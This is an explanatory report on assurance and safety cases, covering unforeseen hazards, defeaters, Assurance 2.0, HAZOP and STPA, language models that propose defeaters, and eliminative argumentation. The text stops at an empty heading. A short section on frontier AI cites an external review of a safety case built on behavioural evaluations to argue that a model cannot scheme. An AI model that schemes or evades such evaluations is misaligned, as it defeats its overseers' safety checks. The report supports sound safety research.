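# Unknown unknowns and residual doubt in assurance cases, from aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI

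## What an assurance case is, and where an unforeseen failure enters it

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some critical property, such as security or safety. When the property is safety, the argument is called a safety case. A company that runs an oil platform or builds a drug pump writes one to explain to a regulator, a customer or its own managers why the system is safe enough to use. In a 2007 standard, Britain's Ministry of Defence required the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and to cover a particular use of the system in a particular setting. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) point out in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* that the standard defines none of those adjectives.

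Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into a claim about the system, evidence about its design, construction and testing, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is the newer part, since standards and guidelines generally list only the evidence that a developer must produce. The committee behind a standard presumably had reasons for thinking that evidence sufficient, but readers never see them. An assurance case includes the reasoning, so readers can challenge it.

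An assurance case can be undermined by something nobody thought to include. Rushby observes that to be certain a system is safe, engineers would have to think of every circumstance it will meet and everything that could go wrong. Both sets may be infinite, and engineers have only a finite time to search them.

### From rules to arguments

Britain adopted safety cases because it was dissatisfied with rules. In 1970 the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, who had run the nationalised coal industry, to review the law on safety at work. About 1,000 people a year were dying in work accidents. In *Safety and Health at Work*, the Robens Committee (1972) counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate sets of regulations. The yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s, but the figures within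 the 1960s showed no clear trend. The committee suspected that the old approach had reached a plateau.

Part of the problem was that much of the preventive law followed events that were, in the committee's words, "both unforeseen and disastrous". Parliament legislated on colliery waste tips, for example, after one of them slid onto the village of Aberfan. Old rules also stayed in force after they had stopped being useful. Regulations from 1921 still governed a way of making lead compounds that industry had abandoned.

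The committee's strongest evidence came from a 1966 survey in which factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months. They counted 270 reportable accidents and could attribute only 50 to a clear breach of regulations. They judged that more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, summarise the committee's complaint as two faults. Prescription encouraged people to comply without thinking, and lawmaking was so slow that many rules were out of date before or soon after they took effect.

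The remedy was to put the main responsibility on those who create the risks and those who work with them. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set goals and left employers considerable freedom in how to reach them. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015), a history of the reform, collects critics' objections to it. Patrick Kinnersly thought it "a dangerous myth" that employers and workers share an interest in preventing accidents. Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued that self-regulation breaks down once budget cuts stop the regulator from enforcing the law. Both objections apply to safety cases, since the organisation that wants to run the system also writes the argument that it is safe.

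The principle became a required document only after further disasters. An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and two years later a plant at Seveso in Italy released dioxin. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British regulations required operators of hazardous plants on land to write safety reports. Those regulations did not cover offshore platforms. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, recommended safety cases for every installation, and regulations of 1992 put his main proposals into law, according to the Health and Safety Executive's interim evaluation (1995). In *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, Barrell (1992), who headed the regulator's offshore division, explained that operators at sea now had to demonstrate that their arrangements were adequate and the regulator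 had to accept the demonstration, whereas operators on land only had to supply information.

Rushby reports that reportable accidents in the British offshore industry fell by more than 75 percent within a decade. Safety cases were not the only change, however. Barrell's division grew from about 100 staff to 226 in its first year, and the government planned to raise its yearly budget from £13 million to £35 million. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the written argument from the effect of the additional inspectors.

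The idea that a case must contain an explicit argument came from the nuclear industry. British nuclear engineers had written safety cases since the 1950s, as narratives about a design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor whose safety functions, including emergency shutdown, relied more on computers, and the engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative. So they began to require an argument connecting the evidence to the goals. For years these arguments were still written as long prose, and in 1995 three researchers who studied industrial cases complained that readers had to extract the reasoning themselves.

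Engineers turned to diagrams to solve this problem, and two notations are now common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, shows the argument as a tree of goals, strategies and evidence, and emphasizes its overall structure. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), developed by the firm Adelard, uses different shapes and reverses the arrows, with more space given to justifying each step in words.

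Graydon and Holloway found that, as of 2016, safety cases were used in the British and Australian oil and gas industries, in British railways and defence, and for cars and some American medical devices. Norway's oil and gas industry used a similar process.

### A small case, step by step

Hawkins and colleagues give a generic example in GSN that is about as small as a safety case can be. Written as an outline, it looks like this:

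- Top claim: the system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Strategy: argue over all hazards, using a hazard list. Assumption: all hazards are "completely and correctly identified".
    - Claim: hazard 1 is mitigated. Support: evidence about hazard 1.
    - Claim: hazard 2 is mitigated. Support: two smaller claims, resting on diverse evidence.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. Nobody can test "acceptably safe" directly, so the engineer breaks the top claim into testable pieces. The strategy records the method, which is to go through the hazards one at a time and show that each is under control. Each branch continues down to something concrete, such as a test report or a design analysis.

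The two branches support the statement that every hazard on the hazard list is mitigated. The top claim requires the stronger statement that every hazard the system *has* is mitigated. To get from the first statement to the second, the engineer needs the further premise that every hazard the system has is on the list. That premise is the assumption attached to the strategy.

Now suppose there is a third hazard that nobody thought of. Hazards 1 and 2 are still mitigated, and the evidence about them is still sound, so a reviewer could check both branches line by line and find nothing wrong. But the assumption that these are the only hazards is false, so the top claim no longer follows. An unforeseen failure enters the case through this assumption. Further testing of hazards 1 and 2 would reveal the mistake only by luck, because those tests don't target the third hazard.

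The same authors fill in the pattern for a hypothetical insulin pump, listing five hazards: dangerously low blood sugar, dangerously high blood sugar, electric shock, infection, and allergic reaction to the pump's materials. They note that leaving out a hazard might invalidate the safety claim.

The assumption also reappears further down. To show that low blood sugar is under control, the authors divide the argument by the ways the pump can deliver insulin: the steady background dose, the extra dose at meals or for correction, and the priming of the pump. This list also has to be complete. They then divide the extra doses into those the patient commanded and those the patient did not. That division is logically exhaustive, but people can still miss a dose when they apply it. For example, some pumps take instructions over Bluetooth. If the definitions leave it unclear whether a dose triggered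 by an attacker counts as commanded, the engineers working on each half may suppose that the other half covers it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for stricter assurance cases, want the premise stated openly and supported with its own evidence. They call it a sideclaim, meaning the condition under which a step of the argument is sound. An argument over hazards has two such conditions. The list of hazards must be complete, and dealing with them one by one must amount to dealing with them all. The second condition fails if two hazards are each tolerable alone but dangerous together, though one could also call the combination a further hazard missing from the list. When engineers cannot yet complete a step, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an unsupported sideclaim that reads "something missing here", so that the gap stays visible.

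Regulators may demand completeness outright. Under the offshore rules, Barrell wrote, an operator had to demonstrate that it had identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident. No finite search can meet that requirement if it is taken literally. An operator can show that competent people searched with good methods and found only the hazards listed. This is useful evidence about the quality of the search, but the operator must still assume that the system has no other such hazards.

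### Four things an engineer may not know

Safety engineers distinguish several kinds of uncertainty, and an unforeseen hazard is one of them. Gansch and Adee, who work on automated driving at Bosch, explain three kinds in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023), using an imaginary universe with two planets.

Chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, appears in a safety case as a probability, such as a component's failure rate. For example, an astronomer who records over a long time how often each planet appears in each region of space can estimate the probability of finding a planet in a given region tonight, but can't predict exactly where it will be. This uncertainty depends partly on the astronomer's choice of model, since Newton's laws would predict the position exactly from the starting conditions.

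Next, suppose the planets are lumpy instead of uniform. Newton's laws still hold, but the astronomer does not know how the mass is distributed, so the predictions drift. This is epistemic uncertainty, a known gap in knowledge. The astronomer can say what is missing and what measurement would supply it. Hawkins and colleagues call such a gap in a safety case an assurance deficit. Their example is software that nobody has analysed for infinite loops, a gap that an engineer can record and then close by running the analysis.

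Finally, if there is an undiscovered third planet, both models are wrong, however carefully one estimates the masses of the first two. Gansch and Adee call this ontological uncertainty, which is what people ordinarily mean by an unknown unknown. Their rule of thumb is that a known gap makes a model inaccurate, while an unknown unknown makes it incorrect. They propose measuring the surprise with conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the system once one has the model. Calculating it requires a list of the system's possible states, which would not include the third planet's states before its discovery, so the measure is better suited to describing a surprise than to warning of one.

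Residual doubt is doubt that engineers have identified, have not removed, and have knowingly accepted. In the insulin pump example, Hawkins and colleagues accept the doubt that a patient might tamper with the device, so that the design documents no longer describe it. They accept it because there are no reports of tampering and the pump's own checks would very probably reveal it. They put these reasons in a separate confidence argument, which explains why the safety argument deserves belief. Engineers can also accept a known gap as residual doubt when closing it would cost more than the risk justifies. They cannot do this with an unknown unknown, because nobody can knowingly accept a hazard they have not thought of.

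So an engineer can write three of the four into a case: chance as a probability, a known gap as a named deficit, and residual doubt as a stated doubt with reasons for accepting it. The engineer can only allow for the fourth, unknown unknowns. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes a class of "ontological defeaters", where a defeater is a stated reason why some part of a case may be wrong. But once somebody can state the specific reason, it is no longer an unknown unknown. That leaves the class with only the general remark that there may be hazards nobody has found, which is true of every system and suggests no particular test.

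Readers also cannot detect a missing hazard from the numbers in a case. Fauriat (2026) argues in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that an analyst calculates the margin of error from the factors in the model, so a factor outside the model does not change the margin.

Gansch and Adee list some ways to guard against hazards that nobody has foreseen. Designers can keep the system simple and restrict where it operates, so that it is less likely to encounter something new. They can add redundant parts whose weaknesses differ. After release, they can monitor the system in the field and correct it. For unknown unknowns, monitoring and correction get more trust than redundancy, because designers can build in only what they already know. Gansch and Adee still want the safety case to show that the developer has dealt with this kind of uncertainty. In practice that means claims about precautions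 and procedures, since there is no hazard to name.

### The same gap in a case for an AI model

A frontier AI safety case is a structured argument that one of the most capable general-purpose AI models is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. Much of the evidence so far comes from behavioural evaluations, which test what a model does on chosen tasks without examining why. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the case Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro depends heavily on these evaluations.

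How much doubt such evidence leaves depends on how far anyone can check the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that little residual doubt remains when a system is bounded and engineers can test it directly, because they can compare their answer with the system itself. If the system's environment is unbounded or its behaviour is emergent, as seems true of a widely deployed AI model, they can check the answer only in part and have to state the remaining doubt.

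In the small case above, behavioural evaluation results belong at the bottom of the tree, as evidence that a listed hazard is under control. The assumption that the list is complete is higher up, and a good score on chosen tasks does little to support it. Engineers in older industries have had decades to develop protections against hazards missing from their lists. The question is which of those protections still work for a frontier AI model when the evidence is mostly that it passed its tests.

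## Defeaters: how doubts are found, recorded and settled

The most direct way to guard against an overlooked failure is to ask people to doubt the assurance case and write down their doubts. Safety engineers call these written doubts defeaters, a term they took from philosophers who study how new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. Someone then has to answer each doubt, and later readers can check the answer.

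### Three ways to attack an argument

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), explain the types of defeater using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. This argument relies on the rule that if something is a bird, it can fly. Each type of defeater attacks a different part of the argument.

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the conclusion. Tweety is a penguin, so Tweety can't fly.
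- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat, so it is false that Tweety is a bird.
- An undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a juvenile, so the premise is true and the conclusion is uncertain.

Bats can fly, so the undermining defeater leaves the conclusion true and removes only the reason for believing it. A safety case can fail in the same way if engineers ran all their tests on the wrong version of the software, even though the system may be safe.

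The engineering example in the same paper is a keypad on a medical device. The engineers want to show that its design won't cause people to enter wrong values. They think of three design errors: a user may hit two keys at once, the markings may be ambiguous, or one press may register twice. Each is a rebutting defeater. After dealing with all three, the engineers infer that they have dealt with the keypad's design errors in general. An undercutting defeater for this inference is that they may have missed a relevant design error.

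Until somebody discovers an unforeseen failure, it is covered only by the general undercutting doubt that the list of hazards may be incomplete. Once discovered, it becomes a rebutting defeater because, as Goodenough (2015) notes in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, the presence of a hazard contradicts the claim that the system is safe. People search for defeaters to turn the general doubt into specific ones they can act on.

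People can doubt good test results too. If the device's logs show no user errors, they may still be unreliable because somebody kept them badly. Even accurate logs prove little if there were too few trials, or if the users or conditions were untypical. Goodenough and colleagues concede that people can raise doubts forever. They stop when no further doubt seems credible, which is a matter of judgement.

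### From a vague doubt to a settled one

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out how to handle doubts in the stricter kind of assurance case that Bloomfield and Rushby had proposed. A doubt can start as a note, "I think there is something wrong here", which a reviewer attaches to part of the argument without needing to know what is wrong.

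Somebody then has to investigate the worry. If it is baseless, they dismiss it. Otherwise they restate it as a specific counter-claim, for example that the justification for this step is inadequate, and build a subcase under it, which is a small argument with its own evidence.

If the subcase sustains the defeater, the case has a flaw, and the system may have one too. The engineers must then change the case, the system or both, for example by adding a monitor that detects and masks the dangerous condition during operation. If the flaw is minor enough, they can instead accept it as a residual risk and record why. If the subcase refutes the defeater, the original argument stands. The engineers can keep a settled defeater in the file as a comment, so that the next reviewer with the same worry can find the answer.

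One way to refute a defeater is to aim a second defeater at it, but the second needs its own grounds. Suppose the claim is that a pump is safe, and the first defeater is that it is not. A second defeater that only denies the first restates the original claim. The second defeater therefore usually attacks a particular claim in the first one's subcase.

Until somebody settles a defeater, it affects every claim above it. Assurance 2.0 gives each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim normally counts as true only if all the claims directly beneath it are true, along with its sideclaim, the condition that makes the step sound. Even one open defeater, however vague, makes the claim it points to unsupported. The claim above that then becomes unsupported too, and so on up to the top.

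A sustained defeater leaves a claim unsupported but does not usually make it false, because a flaw in the reasons for a claim does not show that the claim is wrong. For example, if Tweety is a bat, the argument that Tweety can fly because it is a bird fails, but Tweety can still fly. When engineers accept a defeater as a residual risk, the rules give it the value "false" even though nobody has refuted it, so the top claim can be evaluated as true. Readers then have to check the written justification to see what the engineers accepted, because the logic no longer shows it.

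The software for Assurance 2.0 also treats each step of reasoning as sound unless somebody has attached a defeater to it. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this over a tick-box because a defeater can record the reason for a doubt. But a finished case that nobody has criticised then gets the same result as one that has survived years of criticism. Only the settled defeaters show the difference, which is a good reason to keep them.

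### A light that works now

Their worked example concerns the gap from which unforeseen failures enter a case. An electrician has installed a new light and wants to show that it is OK. The argument covers the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and a sideclaim states that nothing else needs considering. A reviewer attaches a defeater to the sideclaim, on the grounds that the three cases are not enough. Any of the parts might be OK now and fail soon. Halfway through the investigation, the argument looks like this:

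- Top claim: the light is OK. *Unsupported.*
  - The bulb is OK, the switch is OK, and the wiring is OK. *All true.*
  - Sideclaim: these are the only cases to consider. *Unsupported.*
    - Defeater: the three cases are not enough. *Unsupported.*
      - The bulb is OK now but wears out. *False.* A second defeater, that the bulb has a long life, refutes this, and the evidence is that the bulb is an LED.
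      - The switch is OK now but may soon fail. *Unsupported.*
      - The wiring is OK now but may soon fail. *Unsupported.*

Any one of the three possible failures would sustain the reviewer's defeater, so ruling out the bulb does not refute it. Nobody has checked the switch or the wiring, so the defeater stays open and the top claim stays unsupported, even though every part of the light works.

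The electrician sees that future failure is a real concern and rewrites the case. He or she redefines "OK" to mean that the light works now and should keep working for a stated time, and splits the argument into separate branches for the present and the future. Bloomfield and colleagues add that in practice an engineer would simply accept that lights can fail and revise the case at once.

The original list of parts had no obvious gap. The electrician had overlooked time, which was hidden in the word "OK", and a more careful inventory of parts would not have revealed the oversight. A reader may also wonder about a power cut, which none of the branches obviously covers. The notation can be used to record that doubt, but only once somebody has thought of it.

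### Why the standard is indefeasibility

Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, draws on the theory of knowledge to answer how many doubts engineers must settle before they can stop. Philosophers traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. Bertrand Russell described a case that challenges this definition. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she is right only by luck.

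A safety engineer would complain that Alice never considered whether the clock was working. Some philosophers similarly repaired the definition by requiring the justification to be indefeasible, meaning that no further information would undo it.

This repair needs adjusting because some defeaters are misleading. Suppose we see Tom Grabit steal a library book, but his mother says that Tom is away and has an identical twin. Her statement would undermine our belief, except that she has dementia and there is no twin. The requirement therefore becomes that every defeater must itself be defeated, which is the same idea as the second defeater in Assurance 2.0.

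Nobody can check a case against all the information in the world, so Rushby gives a more realistic version in which "we cannot imagine any" new information that would change the verdict. Meeting this version depends on the team's imagination as well as on the system, so an unimaginative team could satisfy it sooner than a good one.

He anticipates the objection that no one can know they have thought of all the unknown unknowns. He replies by moving the doubt into the sideclaim that the hazard list is complete. Engineers can then manage the doubt with evidence about the method they used to look for hazards, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked before. Given that sideclaim, the step to "the system is safe" follows strictly.

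Many safety engineers accept inductive arguments, in which the evidence makes a claim probable without proving it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) describes safety arguments as mostly inductive. Rushby regards an inductive step as an admitted gap that a defeater can fill, because its writer is saying that the claim holds under the listed conditions but that there may be other conditions. He would rather have engineers list the conditions and declare "this is where we make our stand".

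The strict form requires somebody to write down the evidence that no hazard is missing, which gives reviewers specific evidence to challenge. It does not by itself make a missing hazard less likely, and both forms carry the same uncertainty. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

Rushby also separates limited evidence from faulty evidence. Testing covers only a sample of what a system might do, a weakness he calls graduated defeat, and engineers can reduce it by testing more. More tests don't help if the method for deciding whether a test passed is faulty, which he calls noetic defeat. An overlooked hazard looks noetic because something is missing altogether, but his remedy treats it as graduated, with the doubt depending on how much good evidence supports the search for hazards. This is reasonable to the extent that searching harder finds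 the missing hazards. He grants that the whole approach requires engineers to be able to enumerate the space of possibilities, and that this may not be possible for software with an opaque internal structure, such as software produced by machine learning.

### Searching the system

Evidence that a hazard list is complete comes mostly from hazard analysis, in which engineers search the system for ways it could cause harm. Two widely used methods work by forcing people to ask questions they might otherwise skip.

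Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team goes through the design one section at a time. For each section it lists the quantities that matter, such as flow, pressure and temperature, and combines each with a fixed set of guide words: no, more, less, reverse, as well as, part of, other than. For every combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause it and what would follow.

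Guide words can be applied, for example, to the flow of insulin from a pump to a patient. "No flow" suggests a blocked tube or an empty reservoir. "More flow" suggests a dose programmed twice, "as well as" suggests air in the line, and "other than" suggests insulin of the wrong strength. These ideas are unremarkable, but a tired team might miss one without the guide words.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT and starts from control instead of flow. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, including people. For each command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous case could happen.

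One of the pump's commands is "deliver a dose", which is dangerous when the patient's blood sugar is already low. That could happen if a confirmation signal got lost, so that the pump's memory showed no dose and the software ordered another. No part has broken here, so a search for broken parts can easily miss this kind of accident. STPA is good at finding them.

Both methods depend on a description of the system. The HAZOP team works from design drawings, and the STPA analysts work from their control diagram. If the drawing leaves out the pump's Bluetooth connection, the team can apply all its guide words properly and never ask about an attacker who sends commands by radio. The methods therefore provide good evidence that people asked the standard questions about everything in the description, but much weaker evidence that the description included everything that mattered.

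### Searching the argument

Engineers can look for sources of doubt in the argument as well as in the system. When they search the argument, the main obstacle is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who write safety cases usually start out hoping to show that the system is safe.

The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. According to Hawkins, Haddon-Cave found that the actual case "missed the key dangers" and was essentially a paperwork exercise. Leveson has made similar criticisms of safety cases in general.

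Hawkins thinks engineers need a better process more than new notations. In his method, they write one level of the argument, look for challenges to it, decide how to address them, and do so before writing the next level. Once the case is ready, it goes to independent review, and later changes to the system trigger updates. The pauses between levels are meant to make engineers treat each claim as a proposal while the design is still easy to change.

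Rushby wants several reviewers with different points of view to ask "what if this happens" and "what if that is not true". This could produce many silly objections, but he says a good case makes them easy to dismiss because it already contains the replies. That seems right for repeated objections, though a new one still takes time to assess, even if it turns out to be silly.

Checklists can help reviewers who don't know where to begin. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* draws seven broad categories of defeaters from published arguments, and most of its examples are about small drones. One category is logical fallacies, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault, or that a drone can manage an eight-minute flight because it managed two one-minute flights. Contextual defeaters concern the conditions of use, such as stronger wind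 than expected. Defeaters of evidence validity include a maximum wind speed test that left out turbulence.

The researchers based the list on only six safety arguments from ten papers, which they drew from their own work and a search of twenty years of literature. Many publications contained parts of a safety case but no defeaters. The researchers warn that a list built from past publications may reinforce familiar patterns and miss new kinds of risk.

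Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA, in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, ask what a search for defeaters adds to ordinary safety analysis. They note that some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are just failure conditions. This objection applies to part of the taxonomy. A competent hazard analysis should already have covered strong wind or a loose battery. It would probably miss the inference from two short flights to a long one, because that mistake is in the argument rather than the drone.

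*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team behind the taxonomy, reviews 46 papers and derives 16 items that a record of a defeater should contain. It arranges them on a card under six headings: who, what, when, where, why and how. The card records who raised the doubt and their expertise, which version of the system it concerned, why it mattered, how the engineers dealt with it, and what should prompt them to revisit it. It also preserves arguments that the engineers rejected.

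These details matter most when the system changes or the people who understood it leave. A doubt that engineers rightly dismissed for one model of drone may be serious for the next. Gohar and colleagues have so far tried the cards on two case studies and leave user studies to future work. A card cannot record a doubt that nobody had, but a collection of dated cards could still help show how complete the search was. If reviewers found as many serious defeaters in the latest round as in earlier ones, there are probably more to find.

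### Language models that propose defeaters

Because thinking of doubts is slow and depends on experience, several groups have asked large language models to do it. In one experiment that Graydon and Lehman review, researchers gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, and compared its defeaters with ones that people had written. The model fully matched more than half of the human-written defeaters.

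*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger evaluation on two industrial safety cases, one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. A model produced 171 defeaters. One was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single system to detect dangerous losses from the particle beam. The cases' developers confirmed 25 percent of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors.

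In a talk with the same title, Viger (2025) reported that about 52 percent of the 171 were concrete about what the problem was, where in the case it lay and why it mattered. About 5 percent were irrelevant or incoherent and could not be repaired. So at least a quarter of the output was specific and well formed, but the developers did not confirm it.

Viger's group also had eight practitioners use the tool while working on safety cases. The practitioners added about 32 percent of the model's suggestions to their cases. About 23 percent of the defeaters came only from the practitioners and about 30 percent only from the model, which suggests that the two work better together than alone.

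Judging which defeaters are good is hard. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured the agreement between the scores that two expert reviewers had given Viger's defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from –0.02 to 0.44. The lowest was for the scores on whether the cruise-control defeaters gave a good reason. The reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, or 56 percent, but both gave the top score so often that chance alone would have produced about 57 percent agreement.

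Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on defeaters whose scores the reviewers agreed on. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means it matched the human labels perfectly. This would save reviewers time. But the classifier predicts what experts think of a defeater's wording and reasoning, not whether the doubt points to a real fault. It also learned from the easier cases, since the reviewers had agreed on them.

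Viger argues that a model's mistakes do little harm here, because a false defeater creates false doubt and leads at worst to too much caution. That is a fair point about any single defeater, but large numbers of them could do more damage. Under Assurance 2.0, somebody has to settle each one before the top claim can count as true, and an engineer who has just dismissed a hundred bad suggestions may dismiss the next one too quickly. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, worries that a long, persuasive list can obscure the important issues and replace thinking.

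Graydon and Lehman are more sceptical. They found 14 works on language models and assurance cases, only eight of which tested whether the idea worked. The test arguments were small academic examples from papers old enough to be in the models' training data, so a model might have been reproducing them. They also suggest that a fairer comparison would give people a good checklist of defeaters and see whether the model still adds anything. The models in all these experiments date from early 2025 or before. Today's models are far stronger, so the percentages are probably out of date, but the problems with the test design remain.

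### What the experiments can show about doubts nobody raised

An experiment that compares a model's defeaters with a human list can count a doubt as missed only if it is on the list. Asking developers to confirm the model's suggestions shows how many were worthwhile, but not how many doubts the model missed. Neither design measures the doubts that both the people and the model missed.

Bloomfield tried to estimate their number with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose you catch 40 fish in a lake, tag them and put them back. Later you catch 50, and 20 of those have tags. Tagged fish make up 40 percent of the second catch, so the 40 you tagged are probably about 40 percent of all the fish in the lake, which would put the total at about 100. The estimate is the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish caught both times.

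He asked ChatGPT and Gemini for defeaters to the claims in a project report, and treated their two lists as the two catches. He estimated a total of about 70 defeaters from an overall list of 40, and about 30 from the 20 most important, which he called the "fat fish". He called the numbers "not meaningful" and offered them only as a hint of an approach.

The method assumes that the two catches are independent, but Bloomfield points out that catches from models with similar training data are not. Such models tend to raise the same doubts, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Another problem is that doubts neither model can raise appear in neither list, so the estimate is the same however many there are. A better choice of models would not fully solve this.

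In one example from his own experience, neither model found the defeater he considered most important, though they found the general class it belonged to. He could notice the omission only because he already had that defeater in mind.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by taking a safety case written before an accident, concealing what happened, and seeing whether reviewers or models find the hazard that caused it. For a model, the accident would have to be more recent than its training data. None of these experiments worked that way. Such a test would still be limited to hazards that have since come to light, but they would be hazards that the people who wrote the case had actually missed.

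## Eliminative argumentation: confidence as doubts removed

Eliminative argumentation starts with doubts, rather than having reviewers add them to an existing argument. Engineers list reasons a claim might be wrong and gain confidence in it only by removing those reasons. Goodenough defines this confidence as "absence of doubt".

The idea behind eliminative argumentation goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that people establish a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later turned this into a way to grade how well a claim is supported. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein applied Cohen's system to assurance cases in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012). They first called their method eliminative induction and renamed it eliminative argumentation in 2015.

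Suppose engineers have thought of *n* reasons to doubt a claim and have removed *i* of them. Cohen called *i*/*n* the Baconian probability of the claim. Goodenough and colleagues later wrote it as *i*|*n*, which they read as "*i* out of *n*". It is not a fraction, so 2|4 does not reduce to 1|2, because 2|4 leaves two doubts and 1|2 leaves one. A score of 0|4 means only that nobody has removed any of the four doubts yet, and the claim may well be true, whereas an ordinary probability of zero means that something is impossible.

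### What a passed test is worth

The 2012 report explains the method with a small program made of four blocks of code. The engineers want to show that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. There are four doubts, one for each block, and running a block successfully removes the doubt about it. A successful test that runs blocks 1, 2 and 4 therefore raises the score from 0|4 to 3|4.

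If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error, the probability that the program is free of them rises only from 99.6 percent before testing to 99.9 percent afterwards. Goodenough and colleagues think the count gives more insight into why the test should increase our confidence. It shows more clearly what the test achieved, but someone deciding whether to release the program would also want to know the 99.9 percent figure.

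The engineers also have to doubt the test result, because they may have judged success wrongly, tested an old version, or misidentified which blocks ran. Nobody has removed any of these three doubts. An eighth doubt, whether the claim follows from the result, is removed because the reasoning is true by definition. The full score is therefore 4|8.

In this method, a passed test adds confidence only by removing doubts, so repeating the test on blocks 1, 2 and 4 adds none. Similarly, if 15,000 successful tests are enough to remove a doubt about how often a system fails, another 15,000 do not increase Baconian confidence. The extra tests would matter only if the engineers made a more demanding claim.

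### The keypad, doubt by doubt

The keypad on a medical device, which Goodenough and colleagues use to explain defeaters, also shows how they count them. One of the claims is that the keypad's markings are unambiguous. The engineers have two pieces of evidence: a design review that found no ambiguities, and logs that show no user errors. The authors draw the claim, the doubts and the evidence in a diagram called a confidence map. As an outline, it looks like this:

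- Claim: the keypad markings are unambiguous.
  - Doubt: analysis of the design may reveal ambiguities. *Evidence against this: the design review found none.*
    - The reviewers may have looked at a design that is no longer current. *Removed.*
    - The review process may have been deficient. *Removed, because it followed accepted practice.*
  - Doubt: users may make errors because they misread the markings. *Evidence against this: the logs show no user errors.*
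    - The logs may be inaccurate. *Removed.*
    - There may have been too few trials to expose an ambiguity. *Removed.*
    - The users may have been untypical. *Remains.*
    - The conditions of use may have been untypical. *Remains.*

The map contains eight doubts, but Goodenough and colleagues count only the six at the lowest level, because these replace the two more general doubts above them. The engineers have removed four of the six, so the score is 4|6.

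People can use the two remaining doubts to decide what to do next, which they could not do with the score alone. If the users in the trials were all engineers at the company, for example, the next trial could use nurses on a busy ward.

### A doubt that no keypad test can remove

The most important doubt for an unforeseen failure is that the engineers' list of design errors may leave out a relevant one. This doubt is one level higher in the argument, where ambiguous markings are one of the three errors listed.

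Suppose a light press on the decimal point sometimes fails to register, so that a nurse who types 1.5 gets 15. This error is not one of the three listed, so the keypad could pass every test for those and still have it.

A trial with real users might reveal the error by luck. That would confirm the doubt, and the engineers would add the error to the list. But if the trial reveals nothing, they know only that no unlisted error showed up with those users under those conditions, so a keypad test can't remove the doubt.

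A similar doubt about the program with four blocks is that somebody may have overlooked a block. Engineers can remove that doubt by listing every block, because the program is a finite text. They have no comparable text that contains every way of entering a wrong dose. Eliminative argumentation is strongest when engineers can prove that they have listed all the possibilities. Goodenough and colleagues accept that engineers usually can't, since a system's surroundings may change and people may use it in ways nobody imagined.

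### Problems with the count

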